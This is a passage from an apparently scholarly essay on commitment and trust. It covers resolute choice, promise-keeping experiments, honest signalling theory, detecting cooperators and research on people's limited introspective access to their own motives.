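McClennen developed his theory of *resolute choice* most fully in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). He contrasts the resolute chooser with a *sophisticated* one, who predicts what he will want later and rejects any plan he wouldn't then carry out. The sophisticated chooser can't intend to drink the toxin, so he gets nothing. A resolute chooser settles on the best plan at the start and sticks to it because it is his plan. If a day of illness is as bad for him as losing $10,000, he ends up $990,000 ahead. He can see his motives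 and could refuse to drink, so he is committed in the sense Zarncke's reader had in mind.

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) reaches a similar position using Hume's farmers. The farmer whose corn is ripe first is about to sell his land and retire to Florida, where he will never meet his neighbour again. He is a poor liar, so he will get his neighbour's help only if his assurance that he will return it is sincere. But he can't be sincere if he expects to have no reason to return it. Gauthier's solution is that the farmer should compare whole courses of action. He would gain most by giving a sincere assurance and then breaking it, but he can't choose that course as a whole, because an assurance he planned to break wouldn't be sincere. The best course he can choose is to give the assurance and honour it, and Gauthier thinks this gives him a reason to help when the time comes.

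Gauthier also considers a rival proposal that resembles the argument for self-opacity. The farmer could get himself to believe, falsely, that he will have a good enough reason to return the help, and then give his assurance sincerely. The proposal's imagined defender concedes that the farmer can't arrange to lose the belief as soon as he has been helped, because his neighbour might realise this and not trust him. Gauthier objects to the standard of rationality that makes the belief false. A person's reasons are supposed to serve his aim of living as well as possible, so it is troubling if he can expect to do worse by acting on them than he otherwise might.

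Gauthier's test for whether someone should carry out a plan is whether he does better by carrying it out than if he had never adopted it. The farmer who returns his neighbour's help passes this test, as does the person who drinks the toxin. A government whose nuclear threat has failed to prevent an attack fails it, because retaliating would leave the government worse off than if it had never made the threat.

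Critics reply, much as they did to constrained maximisation, that a good reason to intend something isn't a good reason to do it. Levy's *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* rejects two attempts to connect these reasons. One is the claim that an intention is a promise to oneself, and the other is Gauthier's argument from self-interest. Mele's *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle* (1996) also criticises both Gauthier's and McClennen's answers.

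Hinchman (2010), in *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self*, discusses a "no-regret" condition that Michael Bratman proposed to explain why some intentions are stable. Roughly, it makes sense to stick to a plan if you will be glad afterwards that you did. This condition separates ordinary temptation from the toxin case. Three days after painting Bill's house, Rose will be glad she didn't go to the beach, but the person who drank the toxin will wish he had poured it away, and the farmer in Florida will wish he had kept his afternoon free. So the case for resolution is weakest in a single exchange that nobody will follow up, which is where the farmer's neighbour most needs it.

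*Resolutions and Rational Bootstrapping (2009)* suggests that people can sometimes create the missing reason with what the psychiatrist George Ainslie calls "private side bets". You stake your confidence in your own resolutions on keeping each one. If you pour the toxin away, you will find it harder to believe yourself the next time you resolve to do something. If that confidence is worth more to you than a day without pain, you have a reason to drink, and you can foresee that reason at midnight. The bet works better the more closely you keep track of your resolutions, so self-knowledge supports the commitment in this case. The bet fails if you can easily persuade yourself that the toxin was an exception.

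The philosopher David Velleman gives another reason to think that self-understanding favours honesty. Someone who says "I'll cooperate" while planning to defect may imagine how the plan looks to his partner. If his partner would see through it, he should drop it. But if his partner would expect him to drop it, it might work after all, and his reasoning never settles. Velleman thinks people can't govern themselves well with such an unstable view of what they are doing, so they have some reason to be sincere. Hinchman replies that a cheat can look at his plan through the eyes of a real or imaginary accomplice. The accomplice also sees through the deception, but that gives the cheat no reason to abandon it, so he can understand himself perfectly well and go on cheating.

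### Experiments on keeping promises

Many people keep promises they could safely break. *Promises on the go* reports two field experiments with 406 German students at a cafeteria. In the first, students received €4 and promised to pay back at least half of it. Breaking the promise had no foreseeable penalty, but 63% kept it. In a control group that simply decided whether to return money, only 22% did.

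The preprint *Self-Enforcing Commitment* gives an explanation similar to Zarncke's revised view. It proposes that people keep promises by default and that breaking one takes deliberate effort, which leaves them with less mental control for whatever they do next. People who expect this loss may keep a promise even if nobody would punish them for breaking it.

In the experiment, 514 UK adults played a one-shot *trust game*, in which one player can entrust money to another, the *trustee*, who then decides whether to return any. Trustees could promise to return money and then keep or break the promise. Afterwards they did a working-memory task, and the two groups differed only in the bonus for this task, $1 or $20. If breaking a promise uses up mental control, people should be less willing to break one when they need the remaining control to earn $20 rather than $1.

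Trustees broke their promises less often when the bonus was $20, with an odds ratio of 0.62 (p = .019). If 40% had broken them with the small bonus, for example, this ratio would mean that about 29% did with the large one. The result fits the theory, but it could also be that people who expect to earn $20 care less about the money they could gain by cheating. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could offer some trustees the same $20 for a task that needs no concentration.

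Even if the theory is right, it doesn't support the third step of the self-opacity argument. These trustees would be keeping their promises partly because they anticipated something about their own minds, whether or not they could have put it into words.

If promises hold only because people can't rewrite a habit on the spot, a long delay should weaken them. In *The Persistent Power of Promises*, Ederer and Schneider (2018) had 707 students in Zurich and at Yale play a trust game in pairs. If the first player trusted the second, the second player (the trustee) could keep $42 and leave her partner with nothing, or take $30 and give him a five in six chance of $36. A partner who got nothing couldn't tell whether the trustee had cheated him or he had been unlucky. Some trustees could send a message beforehand, and most of those messages contained promises. The trustees then chose at once, within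 a day of leaving the laboratory, or three weeks later.

Trustees who couldn't send messages chose the generous option 35% to 38% of the time, depending on the delay. Those who could send them chose it 55% to 58% of the time, and the effect was as strong after three weeks as immediately. With about 60 trustees on average in each of the six conditions, the experiment could have missed a modest decline, but the effect of the promises clearly didn't disappear.

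Three weeks is plenty of time to decide to keep an extra $12, so a lack of time can't explain why these promises held. It may not be enough time to retrain a general habit of keeping one's word, and few people would go to the trouble for $12. Zarncke's revised view can therefore still hold as a claim about how slowly such habits change. As another explanation, Ederer and Schneider mention that messages seem to increase trustees' sense of obligation or the guilt they would feel about letting the other player down. People usually know that guilt motivates them but can't switch it off. None of the three studies compared people who understood their motives with people who didn't, so the effect of ignorance itself remains untested.

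### When a commitment turns out to be wrong

A commitment that nobody can inspect is hard to undo. Suppose the house seller in Schelling's example has bound himself to accept no less than $19,000, and the buyer is bound to pay no more than $16,000. There is no sale, though both would have gained from one. Both now want to undo one of the commitments. Schelling points out that this is difficult even when they know what the commitments are, because each would prefer the other to give way. If the buyer didn't know what was making him refuse, he wouldn't know what to undo.

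A promise is a commitment to a partner, who can release the promiser if circumstances change. Threats and firm offers are different, and Schelling stresses that the other side must not be able to release the person bound by them. Companies benefit from the "right" to be sued because nobody would lend to them if they couldn't bind themselves to repay, but a lender can still agree to new terms. Similarly, Bill can release Rose from her promise if she explains what has gone wrong, but he can hardly release her from a disposition that neither of them knows about.

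Zarncke describes similar problems. One is rigidity that people mistake for being true to themselves, as when a friend arrives almost an hour late for lunch and announces that she is hopeless with time. She is predictable, but that doesn't make her a better partner. Another is a defence that outlasts the danger. A boy who learns to hide his anger from a father who punishes it may still be hiding it from his wife thirty years later. If he doesn't know he is hiding it, he won't notice that he no longer needs to.

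The loss can exceed everything a commitment brings in. Suppose Rose usually loses 1 by helping Bill, but one time in twenty she loses 60, because her child is ill and she would have to leave the child alone. If she always returns Bill's help, she gets 3 − 0.95 − 3 = −0.95 on average, so she would do better if nobody trusted her. If her commitment has an exception for illness, she gets 2.05 on average and Bill gets 1.85 instead of 2. The exception lowers Bill's average by 0.15 and raises Rose's by 3.

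To agree on this exception, Rose has to know what she is committed to and recognise when it no longer makes sense. The same knowledge would help her invent excuses, so the exception should depend on something Bill can check, such as a doctor's note.

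## What makes a sign of trustworthiness hard to fake

A doctor's note reassures Bill because Rose can easily get one if her child is ill and would have trouble getting one otherwise. Most of what Bill can learn about a partner is less reliable. He can watch her face, listen to her promises and ask how she has treated other people, but a cheat who knows he does this will try to pass every check. Bill can learn something from a signal only if a cheat can't send it, doesn't gain by sending it, or has no wish to mislead him.

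### Cost, physical connection and shared interest

The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how a cost can keep a signal honest, using education as his example. In a version from the textbook chapter *Signalling*, half of all workers produce goods worth 5.5 and the rest produce 2, and employers can't tell them apart. Suppose a degree costs the abler workers 1.5 in effort and the others 4. If employers pay graduates 5.5 and everyone else 2, abler workers end up with 4 if they study and 2 if they don't, while the others end up with 1.5 if they study and 2 if they don't, so only the abler workers get degrees. Employers can then rely on the degree as a sign of ability even if it taught the graduates nothing. A *costly signal*, in the sense used here, is one that stays honest because it costs dishonest senders more than they gain from it.

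The biologist Amotz Zahavi had a similar idea about animals in 1975. A peacock's train is heavy and conspicuous, and Zahavi argued that it proves the male's quality because only a strong male could survive with such a handicap. In 1990 Alan Grafen published a mathematical model that seemed to confirm this "handicap principle".

An *index*, by contrast, is hard to fake because it is physically tied to what it shows, so it stays reliable even if nobody punishes bluffing. For example, a tiger that scratches a tree as high as it can reach leaves a mark that a smaller tiger can't make.

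A blush is close to being an index of embarrassment, because few people can produce or suppress one at will. The economist Robert Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, points out that a blush may expose a lie, but being known as a blusher can be a great advantage where trust matters. Suppose Bill thinks that 30% of the people who promise to return his help are sincere, and that Rose blushes at 80% of her lies and 10% of her true statements. If she promises without blushing, the probability that she is sincere rises to 66%, and Bill can expect 0.98 from handing over his cap. If a man who never blushes makes the same promise, Bill learns nothing from his pale face. Bill would expect −0.1 from helping him, so he keeps his cap.

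Words can carry information if the speaker and the listener want similar things, even when the words have no physical link to the truth and no direct effect on anyone's payoff. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel proved this for such messages, which are called *cheap talk*. Suppose a roof needs repairs worth anything from nothing to $10,000, with all amounts equally likely. The owner wants to spend exactly what the roof needs, and the builder who inspects it always wants her to spend $1,000 more. He can't credibly name an exact figure, because she would expect him to inflate it. But he can credibly tell her whether the job is small (under $3,000) or large, and she will then spend $1,500 or $6,500. If the roof needs exactly $3,000, he would like her to spend $4,000, which is equally far from both amounts. He therefore prefers $1,500 for any smaller job and $6,500 for any larger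 one, so he has no reason to lie. If he wanted her to spend $2,500 too much, she could learn nothing about the roof from what he said.

In a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, the players' interests are too far apart for cheap talk, meaning promises they can make and break without penalty, to show who is trustworthy. Rose wants Bill's cap whether or not she means to hand over her own, so she will promise to hand it over either way. When promises do influence people, as they did in Ederer and Schneider's experiment, breaking one probably does carry a penalty, because they would feel guilty.

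### When only trustworthy people send the signal

A *separating equilibrium* is one in which different types of people send different signals, so that observers can tell them apart. Let *b* be what a trustworthy person gains when others trust her, and *c* what it costs her to send the signal rather than not send it. Let *b′* and *c′* be the same quantities for an untrustworthy person. Separation requires that

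*b* > *c* and *b′* < *c′*.

Observers must also do better by trusting the people who send the signal and refusing the rest.

Suppose Bill hands over his cap first, and only to people who bring references from five former partners. A trustworthy person gets 2 once Bill trusts her, and a cheat gets 3. Collecting the references lowers a trustworthy person's payoff by 0.5, because she has to make a few phone calls. It lowers a cheat's payoff by 4, because he has to bribe people to vouch for him. The trustworthy person is better off with the references (1.5 instead of 0) and the cheat is worse off (−1 instead of 0), so only trustworthy people bring them. Bill gets 2 from each of those people and never loses his cap to a cheat.

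In a single exchange, a trustworthy person gains 2 from Bill's trust and a cheat gains 3. A signal that costs everyone the same can't separate them, because it would have to cost less than 2 for the trustworthy person to use it and more than 3 to deter the cheat. Bill therefore shouldn't be persuaded by someone who burns a banknote to prove he is serious. Over ten exchanges, however, a trustworthy person gains 20, while a cheat gains 3 once and then loses Bill's custom. Any signal that costs between 3 and 20 now separates them, which is one reason to trust a shop with expensive fittings more than a man selling watches from a suitcase.

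Signals can also work partially. If forged references cost a cheat only 2, he would gain by getting them as long as Bill always believed them. Suppose a fifth of the people who approach Bill are trustworthy. In one equilibrium, half the cheats bring forgeries and Bill trusts two thirds of the people who show him references. Only a third of the people with references are trustworthy, so Bill breaks even, but trustworthy people still gain 0.83 on average. *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories of Signaling* contrasts such hybrid equilibria with the handicap principle, under which complete honesty may require a high cost.

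Someone who doesn't send the expected signal may have nothing to hide. Feltovich, Harbaugh and To (2002) show that the best-qualified people sometimes avoid sending it. A carpenter whom the whole village recommends may not bother to bring references, and if she did, people might wonder why she thought she needed them.

### Honest signals can be free

An honest signal doesn't have to be costly for the people who send it honestly, though many people have concluded from Zahavi's argument that it does. The separating condition requires that the signal cost cheats more than they would gain, but *c*, the cost to honest senders, can be zero or even negative. A roofer who does good work can promise to refund double the price if the roof leaks and pay almost nothing, while the same promise would ruin a bad roofer. Similarly, a doctor's diplomas reassure a patient largely because, as *Signaling Games*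 (2007) notes, doctors face large penalties for misrepresenting their credentials.

Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argue that Zahavi's hypothesis was mistaken and trace how it became the leading explanation of honest signals anyway. Grafen's model, which people took as proof of the hypothesis, relies on signals being relatively less costly for better males, much as degrees are less costly for abler workers in Spence's model. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, work out the general case and prove that the cost to honest senders at equilibrium does not affect whether the signal is stable. That cost can be high, zero or negative, where negative means that the signal benefits the sender whatever the receiver does. A related model, in *Is Signalling of Fighting Ability Costlier for Weaker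 Individuals?*, shows that animals can honestly signal fighting ability at no cost, partly because a weak animal that signals strength may end up fighting a strong one.

In *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022) tested this on 196 students in Budapest. A sender, whom the computer had secretly labelled high or low quality, chose one of two signals. A receiver then decided whether to give the sender a reward of 1,200 forints, and gained only by rewarding high-quality senders and refusing the others. In one condition, the experimenters paid high-quality senders 300 forints for the weaker signal and 100 for the stronger one. Low-quality senders got nothing for the weaker signal and had to pay 1,500 for the stronger one. Choosing the stronger signal for a chance at the reward therefore meant giving up 200 forints for a high-quality sender and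 1,500 for a low-quality one. The signals were highly reliable, although the handicap principle implies that signals shouldn't be honest when honest senders are paid to send them. Across the nine conditions, senders' trade-offs affected honesty far more than the amount honest senders paid.

Roberts, Raihani and colleagues (2021), in *The benefits of being seen to help others*, therefore prefer the term "honest signalling" to "costly signalling". Bill should ask how much trouble a cheat would have had to go to, and whether it would have been worth it, rather than be impressed by how much trouble someone has gone to.

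### Frank's model of a conscience that shows

Frank applied this kind of reasoning to moral feelings. In a 1987 paper, he asked which tastes people would choose if they could, given that they sometimes need to commit themselves to actions that will later look unattractive. He developed the idea in *Passions Within Reason* (1988), which treats emotions as commitment devices. As Collins (2012) explains in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, guilt can stop someone from cheating when she would gain from it, and anger can make her punish a cheat even when she loses more than she gains by doing so. Joseph Harrington commented on the 1987 paper, and Frank replied in 1989.

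The payoffs from the caps game illustrate the argument's several cases. Let *h* be the share of people whose conscience makes them always return help, while the rest cheat.

The two extreme cases turn out the same way as those of Gauthier's opaque and transparent agents. If no one can see whether a person has a conscience, cheats do better and conscience dies out. If everyone can see it at a glance, people with a conscience deal only with each other, and cheating dies out.

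Now suppose some cheats learn to imitate the outward signs, but imperfectly, so that it takes effort to tell them from people with a conscience. Suppose also that making this effort reduces a person's payoff by 0.6. Someone with a conscience who makes the effort finds a partner like herself and gets 2 − 0.6 = 1.4. If she instead trusts the first person she meets, she gives up 1 and gets 3 back with probability *h*, so she expects 3*h* − 1. The two payoffs are equal when *h* is 0.8.

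In this model, when more than 80% of people have a conscience, checking isn't worth the effort, so people stop checking, cheats prosper, and their number grows. When fewer than 80% have one, people check, the cheats find nobody to exploit, and their number falls. The population therefore tends towards four honest people to every cheat. If checking reduced a person's payoff by only 0.3, the balance would be at 90% honest people. In *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, Frank explains why ordinary societies contain both types by the difference between high-trust deals among cooperators and low-trust deals among defectors.

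In this version, an honest person gives up a fixed amount of her payoff to find a partner, however rare honest people are. If she instead gives up 0.6 for every stranger she examines, she will examine 1/*h* of them on average to find an honest one, so her expected payoff is 2 − 0.6/*h*. That is positive only if more than 30% of people are honest. If only a tenth are, she would give up 6 on average to gain 2. So a visible conscience can survive once it is common, but it may have difficulty becoming common. Relatives or small groups of people who already know each other might overcome this difficulty, since they have less need to search.

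Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, describe what they call the Frank-Hirshleifer model, after Frank and the economist Jack Hirshleifer, in which emotions such as sympathy and gratitude make people generous and also produce displays that are hard to fake. They raise another objection, which is that evolution would favour any mutation that let cheats produce the display as easily as honest people do. The fact that a smile is hard to fake now doesn't explain why it stays that way. The paper cites theoretical work suggesting that an endless arms race, in which cheats become better imitators and observers become more sceptical, could still leave a population with frequent cooperation and occasional exploitation.

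### Whether people can pick out cooperators in advance

In 1993 Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested whether people can tell who will cooperate. Students who had never met talked in groups of three for half an hour, knowing they would then play a Prisoner's Dilemma with each other. Afterwards they predicted one another's choices better than chance.

Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, combined this experiment with five similar ones, including three of their own. The pooled odds ratio was 2.19 (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.57), so the odds of predicting cooperation were about twice as high for a partner who went on to cooperate as for one who went on to defect. The results varied a good deal. One of the three new experiments found no accuracy, and another gave an odds ratio of 4. The analysis left out people who announced that they would defect, because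 everyone believed them.

If people trust 60% of cheats, an odds ratio of 2.19 implies that they trust about 77% of cooperators, which is 1.28 times the rate for cheats. In the caps game, Gauthier's constrained maximisers need a ratio of more than 1.5 even when nearly everyone is one of them, so half an hour's conversation wouldn't make cooperation worthwhile for them. But if recipients gained ten times what helpers gave up, instead of three times, the same accuracy would be enough once about 40% of people were constrained. So even this modest ability can support cooperation between strangers when the gains are large and the risk is small.

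It is also unclear what the students were detecting. They knew about the game while they talked, so those who planned to defect already had something to hide. Manson and colleagues instead had 105 students chat in threes for ten minutes before telling them about the game. These students guessed 109 of 206 decisions correctly, when chance would have given about 108. They mostly guessed that a partner would make the same choice they had. Once the researchers adjusted for this, students were more inclined to expect cooperation from people with psychopathic traits.

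Sparks and colleagues object that cheats in such a design have no reason to pose as cooperators, so it is a poor test of whether people can see through deception. That is true, but without any pretence the cheats should have been easier to spot. A better explanation may be that nobody had yet formed a plan during the chat, so there was no intention to detect. If so, people can sometimes detect an intention to cheat, which is useful, but Frank's model requires people to detect a conscience.

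People can tell even less from faces alone. Lohse, Sanchez-Pages and Turiegano (2024), in *The role of facial cues in signalling cooperativeness is limited and nuanced*, showed 300 people photographs of earlier players, half of whom had cooperated. The raters were right 50.8% of the time, which is not reliably better than chance. Schniter and Shields (2024), in *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions*, had 422 raters judge 94 players. Some raters saw a video clip of each player from the seconds before the decision, some saw a photograph, and some were told only the player's gender. First guesses based on clips or photographs were no more accurate than those based on gender alone. In that sample, 86% of women and 61% of men cooperated in the first round. Accuracy rose in every group once raters learned how the players had behaved in that round.

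These weak results don't refute Frank. Lohse and colleagues explain that we should expect signs of bad intentions to be subtle and changeable, because cheats with obvious ones would have found no victims. But a theory that predicts weak detection is hard to distinguish from the simpler view that there is little to detect. Bill would do better to ask what Rose did last time than to study her face.

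### Signs that someone doesn't know their own motives

Zarncke's argument about self-opacity faces a further problem. If Rose's ignorance of her own motives makes her promise more reliable, Bill can benefit only if he knows about her ignorance. He can't observe it directly, so she has to signal it or he has to infer it.

Saying that you are trustworthy is an obvious signal, but an easy one to fake. "I don't know why, but I could never let a friend down" is appealing to hear, and a cheat can say it too, with at least as much to gain from being believed. Bill could press the speaker for reasons, but a cheat can also claim to have none, and someone who can't explain herself looks much like someone who doesn't want to.

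Involuntary reactions seem more promising because they are hard to imitate. If Rose turns pale at the thought of breaking her word, Bill has some evidence that the feeling is strong and that she can't switch it off. But she may know this about herself, just as people who blush easily usually know that they do. Such reactions are evidence that someone lacks control over her motives, but hardly any evidence about whether she understands them.

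Ignorance is unusually easy to fake because anyone who knows an answer can give a wrong one. It is therefore much easier to prove by a test that someone knows something than that she doesn't. Signalling theory suggests a way round this. Bill could offer Rose 4 for correctly naming what makes her keep her promises. If she knows, she loses 4 by pretending not to, which is more than the 3 that even a cheat would gain from Bill's trust. If she doesn't know, she loses nothing by failing the test. Failing therefore meets the separating condition, since only people who are really ignorant can do it without losing more than they could gain.

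The test would still be of little use to Bill. To check Rose's answer, he would already have to know her motive, and he could then use that to decide whether to trust her. He could instead ask her to predict her own behaviour and check the prediction later, but she might predict it well from her past record without understanding it. Bill also wants to know who will keep their word, and the test only shows who knows their own motives. A man who has no idea why he always lets people down would pass as easily as Rose, and so would a man who had deceived himself about his plans.

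Bill could instead reason that most people have limited insight into their motives, so Rose probably does too. This inference doesn't depend on a signal that someone could fake, but it applies to everyone Bill meets, so it gives him no more reason to trust Rose than to trust a cheat.

What Bill can observe is that Rose has kept her word when breaking it would have paid, or that she reacts in ways she can't help. Both are reasons to trust her, and they are equally good reasons if she understands herself completely. (Declining to check what a favour will cost is a different sort of signal, because others can see her do it.)

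### Paying to become a better partner

*Cooperation investments*, a recent paper by Lie-Panis and Hilbe, models efforts that make it easier to cooperate later, such as learning a partner's hobbies or a community's language. A self-aware person can use such efforts as a sign of trustworthiness. They often don't help anyone directly, but they make her a more capable partner and may also show that she intends to be one.

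In the model, one long-lived *actor* meets a series of *choosers*, each of whom decides once whether to trust her. If a chooser trusts her, she gains 1. She can then cheat or return the favour, which lowers her payoff by 0.9 and gives the chooser 1. Later choosers know what she did the last time someone trusted her. Half the actors are patient and value a payoff in the next round at 75% of its worth today. The others are impatient and value it at 25%. With these numbers, no actor returns the favour, because even a patient one would have to give up 0.9 now to keep the next chooser's trust, which is worth only 0.75 to her.

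Suppose an actor can pay *k* once at the start to permanently lower his cost of returning favours from 0.9 to 0.5. A patient actor who has made this investment will return favours, because the next chooser's trust is worth 0.75 to him, which is more than 0.5. An impatient one still won't, because that trust is worth only 0.25 to him. If choosers can't see who has invested, patient actors invest as long as *k* is at most 0.75.

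If choosers can see the investment, they can refuse to trust anyone who hasn't made it. A patient actor who invests then gains 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 in every future round. With her discount factor of 0.75, this is worth 0.5 × 0.75/(1 − 0.75) = 1.5 at the start, so she will invest up to 1.5. An impatient actor who invests can cheat the first chooser and gain 1 in the next round, which is worth 0.25 to him at the start, but nobody trusts him after that. So if the investment, *k*, is between 0.25 and 1.5, only patient actors make it, and choosers can trust anyone who has.

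The investment costs patient and impatient actors the same, but it separates them because patient actors gain more from being trusted. The shop's expensive fittings work for the same reason, but here the money also buys something useful. If *k* is 0.25 or less, impatient actors invest too, and choosers learn nothing from the signal. Choosers will then trust investors only if trusting costs 0.5 or less, compared with any cost up to 1 when the signal separates the types.

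Lie-Panis and Hilbe also simulated populations in which people copy those who do better. Cooperation occurred at higher costs when investments were visible than when they were hidden. At those higher costs, however, it was less frequent than the equilibrium analysis might suggest, and it disappeared before costs reached the theoretical limits. When investing and trusting both had low costs, people cooperated somewhat less if investments were visible. Visible signals therefore don't always help a population that is still learning what they mean.

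This model holds even if a patient actor knows exactly why she learned the language and what she gains by keeping her word. Each time she reconsiders, she finds that by returning the favour she gives up 0.5 to keep something worth 0.75, so looking at her motives gives her no reason to change her mind. Choosers trust her because they can tell that she would rather not cheat, even though she could at any time.

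The signal can fail if some cheats can acquire it more easily than others. A swindler who grew up speaking the language needs no extra effort to speak it. The signal also shows only that someone values future dealings, so it is useless when there won't be any. Even if Hume's farmer had spent years learning to work well with his neighbour, he would have no reason to help with the corn in the week before he left for Florida.

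## Being unable to see one's own processes and not attending to them

People who don't know what drives them may be unable to find out, or they may not have looked. The argument that self-opacity makes commitments hold doesn't distinguish between these cases, but a partner who relies on someone's ignorance needs to know how easily that ignorance could end.

Suppose a doctor prescribes one company's painkiller more often than a rival's because the company paid for her trip to a conference. She says she decides on medical grounds alone. She may have *no access* to the trip's influence, if she would find only medical reasons however hard she thought about her decisions. She may have *slow access*, if she could trace the influence in an hour of careful thought at home but not during a ten-minute appointment. She may be *inattentive*. The conference crosses her mind whenever she writes the prescription,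 and she would notice this if she watched her thoughts, but she is listening to the patient. Or she may be *avoiding* the truth, if she suspects the trip has swayed her but doesn't open the chart of her prescriptions that the hospital offers her.

Her patients get the same painkiller in each case, and the same answer if they ask her why.

### How to tell the four cases apart

The hospital can check the doctor's answer against an independent measure, such as her prescriptions before and after the conference. It can then try different ways to improve the answer and see which ones work.

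| The doctor's situation | Prompting her to watch her thoughts as she prescribes | Giving her time and training | Paying her for an accurate answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access | Doesn't help | Doesn't help | Doesn't help |
| Slow access | Doesn't help | Helps | Helps only if she also has time |
| Inattention | Helps | Helps | Helps if it makes her pay attention |
| Avoidance | Helps little | Helps little | Helps if she values the money more than not knowing |

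A more accurate answer doesn't prove that she has looked inward. She may have read a study of doctors and gifts and applied its findings to herself. Morris (2025), in *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, proposes a similar test for inattention and treats this as the test's hardest problem. One solution is to give observers the same prompts and see whether their guesses about her improve as much as her own reports do.

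Another way to test whether people can observe their own processes is to ask about an effect they would be unlikely to guess. For example, people like things more after seeing them repeatedly, but they usually deny that familiarity influenced them. The effect disappears when all the repetitions come in a row. Someone who could report that familiarity had influenced her in the ordinary case but not in this one would probably be observing the process, since few people would guess that exception.

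If nothing improves the doctor's answer, she may have no access to her own processes, or the training may have been poor. So the test can show that a person could have known, but it can only make it likely that they couldn't.

A proposed measure called *metacognitive intransparency* puts a number on how little people's introspection tells them about what produces their thoughts. If *M* stands for the actual causes and *M̂* for the person's own estimate of them, it is

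*τ* = 1 − *I*(*M*; *M̂*)/*H*(*M*),

where *H*(*M*) is the uncertainty about the causes, in bits, and *I*(*M*; *M̂*) is how much of that uncertainty the estimate removes. Suppose a prescription could have four equally likely causes, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. If introspection reliably narrows them down to two, it removes 1 bit, and *τ* is 0.5. Perfect insight would make *τ* 0, and introspection that revealed nothing would make it 1.

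Intransparency differs from depth of self-reflection, which is how many times a person can step back ("I notice that I'm noticing my worry") before losing track. The doctor could spend an evening thinking about how she thinks about her decisions and never think of the trip. She would then have great depth but high intransparency. A man who realises at once that he snapped at his son because he was hungry has low intransparency here and needs hardly any depth.

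A single value of *τ* can't distinguish the four cases, because a doctor who can't see the influence may score the same as one who won't look for it. Measuring whether *τ* falls when someone prompts, trains or pays a doctor would be more informative.

### Evidence that people miss what influences them

The classic evidence that people lack access to such influences comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when asked whether it had mattered, nearly everyone said no.

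In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon". Memorising the pairs doubled how often they later gave certain related answers, such as "Tide" when asked to name a detergent, from 10% to 20% on average. The students remembered nearly all the pairs, but explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand or that they liked the box.

People also report influences that didn't exist. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a scene from a novel in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version without the description of the baby's messy crib. The description had no detectable effect on how moving students found the scene, but 86% of those who read it said it had made the scene more moving. Students who hadn't read it made similar predictions about its effect. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain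 their reactions with theories about what usually causes such reactions. Their explanations are correct when the theory happens to fit, and an outsider with the same theory would be just as accurate.

They acknowledged that some people may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish. They had also looked for situations in which people would be wrong, although their own predictions of what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. Most importantly, they hadn't alerted anyone to watch their own thinking or coached them in doing so. They accepted that their studies couldn't show that people could never be accurate. The shoppers may therefore have had no access to the effect of position, or they may not have been paying attention to it.

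Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, observed that Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 article was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness research, but that no experimental programme was continuing its work. Their own experiments on *choice blindness* continued that work. In the first, published in 2005, 120 people saw pairs of photographs of faces and chose the more attractive face in each pair. In three of 15 trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the swap at the time in only 13% of these trials, and in no more than 26% even when the researchers counted everyone who later said they had suspected something.

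Most people explained a choice they hadn't made. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, but the woman he had actually chosen wasn't wearing any. These explanations were as detailed, emotional and confident as the ones people gave for their real choices. So people can explain a choice fluently without any access to what produced it, and you can't tell this from their confidence. The experiment doesn't show that people are wrong about their real choices, and some participants may have forgotten which face they picked.

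The philosopher Peter Carruthers's general theory in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011) would explain such results. He argues that we have no direct access to our own judgments and decisions. We interpret ourselves with the same mental faculty that we use to interpret other people, and we do it so quickly that it feels like direct knowledge. The faculty works from what we can perceive, including our behaviour, our circumstances, and the words and images that run through our heads. On this view, a friend who followed the doctor around all day and could hear her inner speech would know her mind about as well as she does.

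If Carruthers is right, nobody has direct access to their decisions, but prompting could still make people's reports more accurate by giving them more evidence to interpret.

### Better questions bring more accurate answers

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) disputes the usual reading of the stockings study, arguing that researchers confuse a mental process with the causes that act on it. A shopper who says she compared the feel of the fabrics may be right, even if she doesn't know that the position of the last pair biased her comparison.

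Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found that people can describe some decisions very accurately. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes, each described by nine features such as size, kitchen quality and traffic, and then reported how much each feature had mattered to them. The researchers compared these reports with how much each feature had actually influenced their choices, which they calculated from the choices themselves. The correlation, which would be 1 for a perfect match, averaged 0.80 in one study, 0.86 in another and 0.57 in a third, which was about films. Given a description of the study of homes, 147 decision scientists predicted a correlation of 0.44 on average. According to *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, earlier studies of this kind typically found correlations between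 0.40 and 0.70.

Better methods may account for part of the improvement. Researchers in the 1970s and 1980s assumed that everyone weighs all the features of each option. In the new studies only 40% of people did so, while the rest took shortcuts such as deciding by a single feature.

To test whether people were only inferring the weights from their own choices, Morris and colleagues showed those choices to observers and paid them to estimate the weights. The choosers were more accurate, although they weren't paid for accuracy. Their reports explained twice as much of the variation in the actual weights as the observers' did for homes, and five times as much for films. The choosers evidently had information that the observers lacked. This doesn't refute Carruthers, who would expect the choosers to do better because they could hear themselves think things like "too much traffic".

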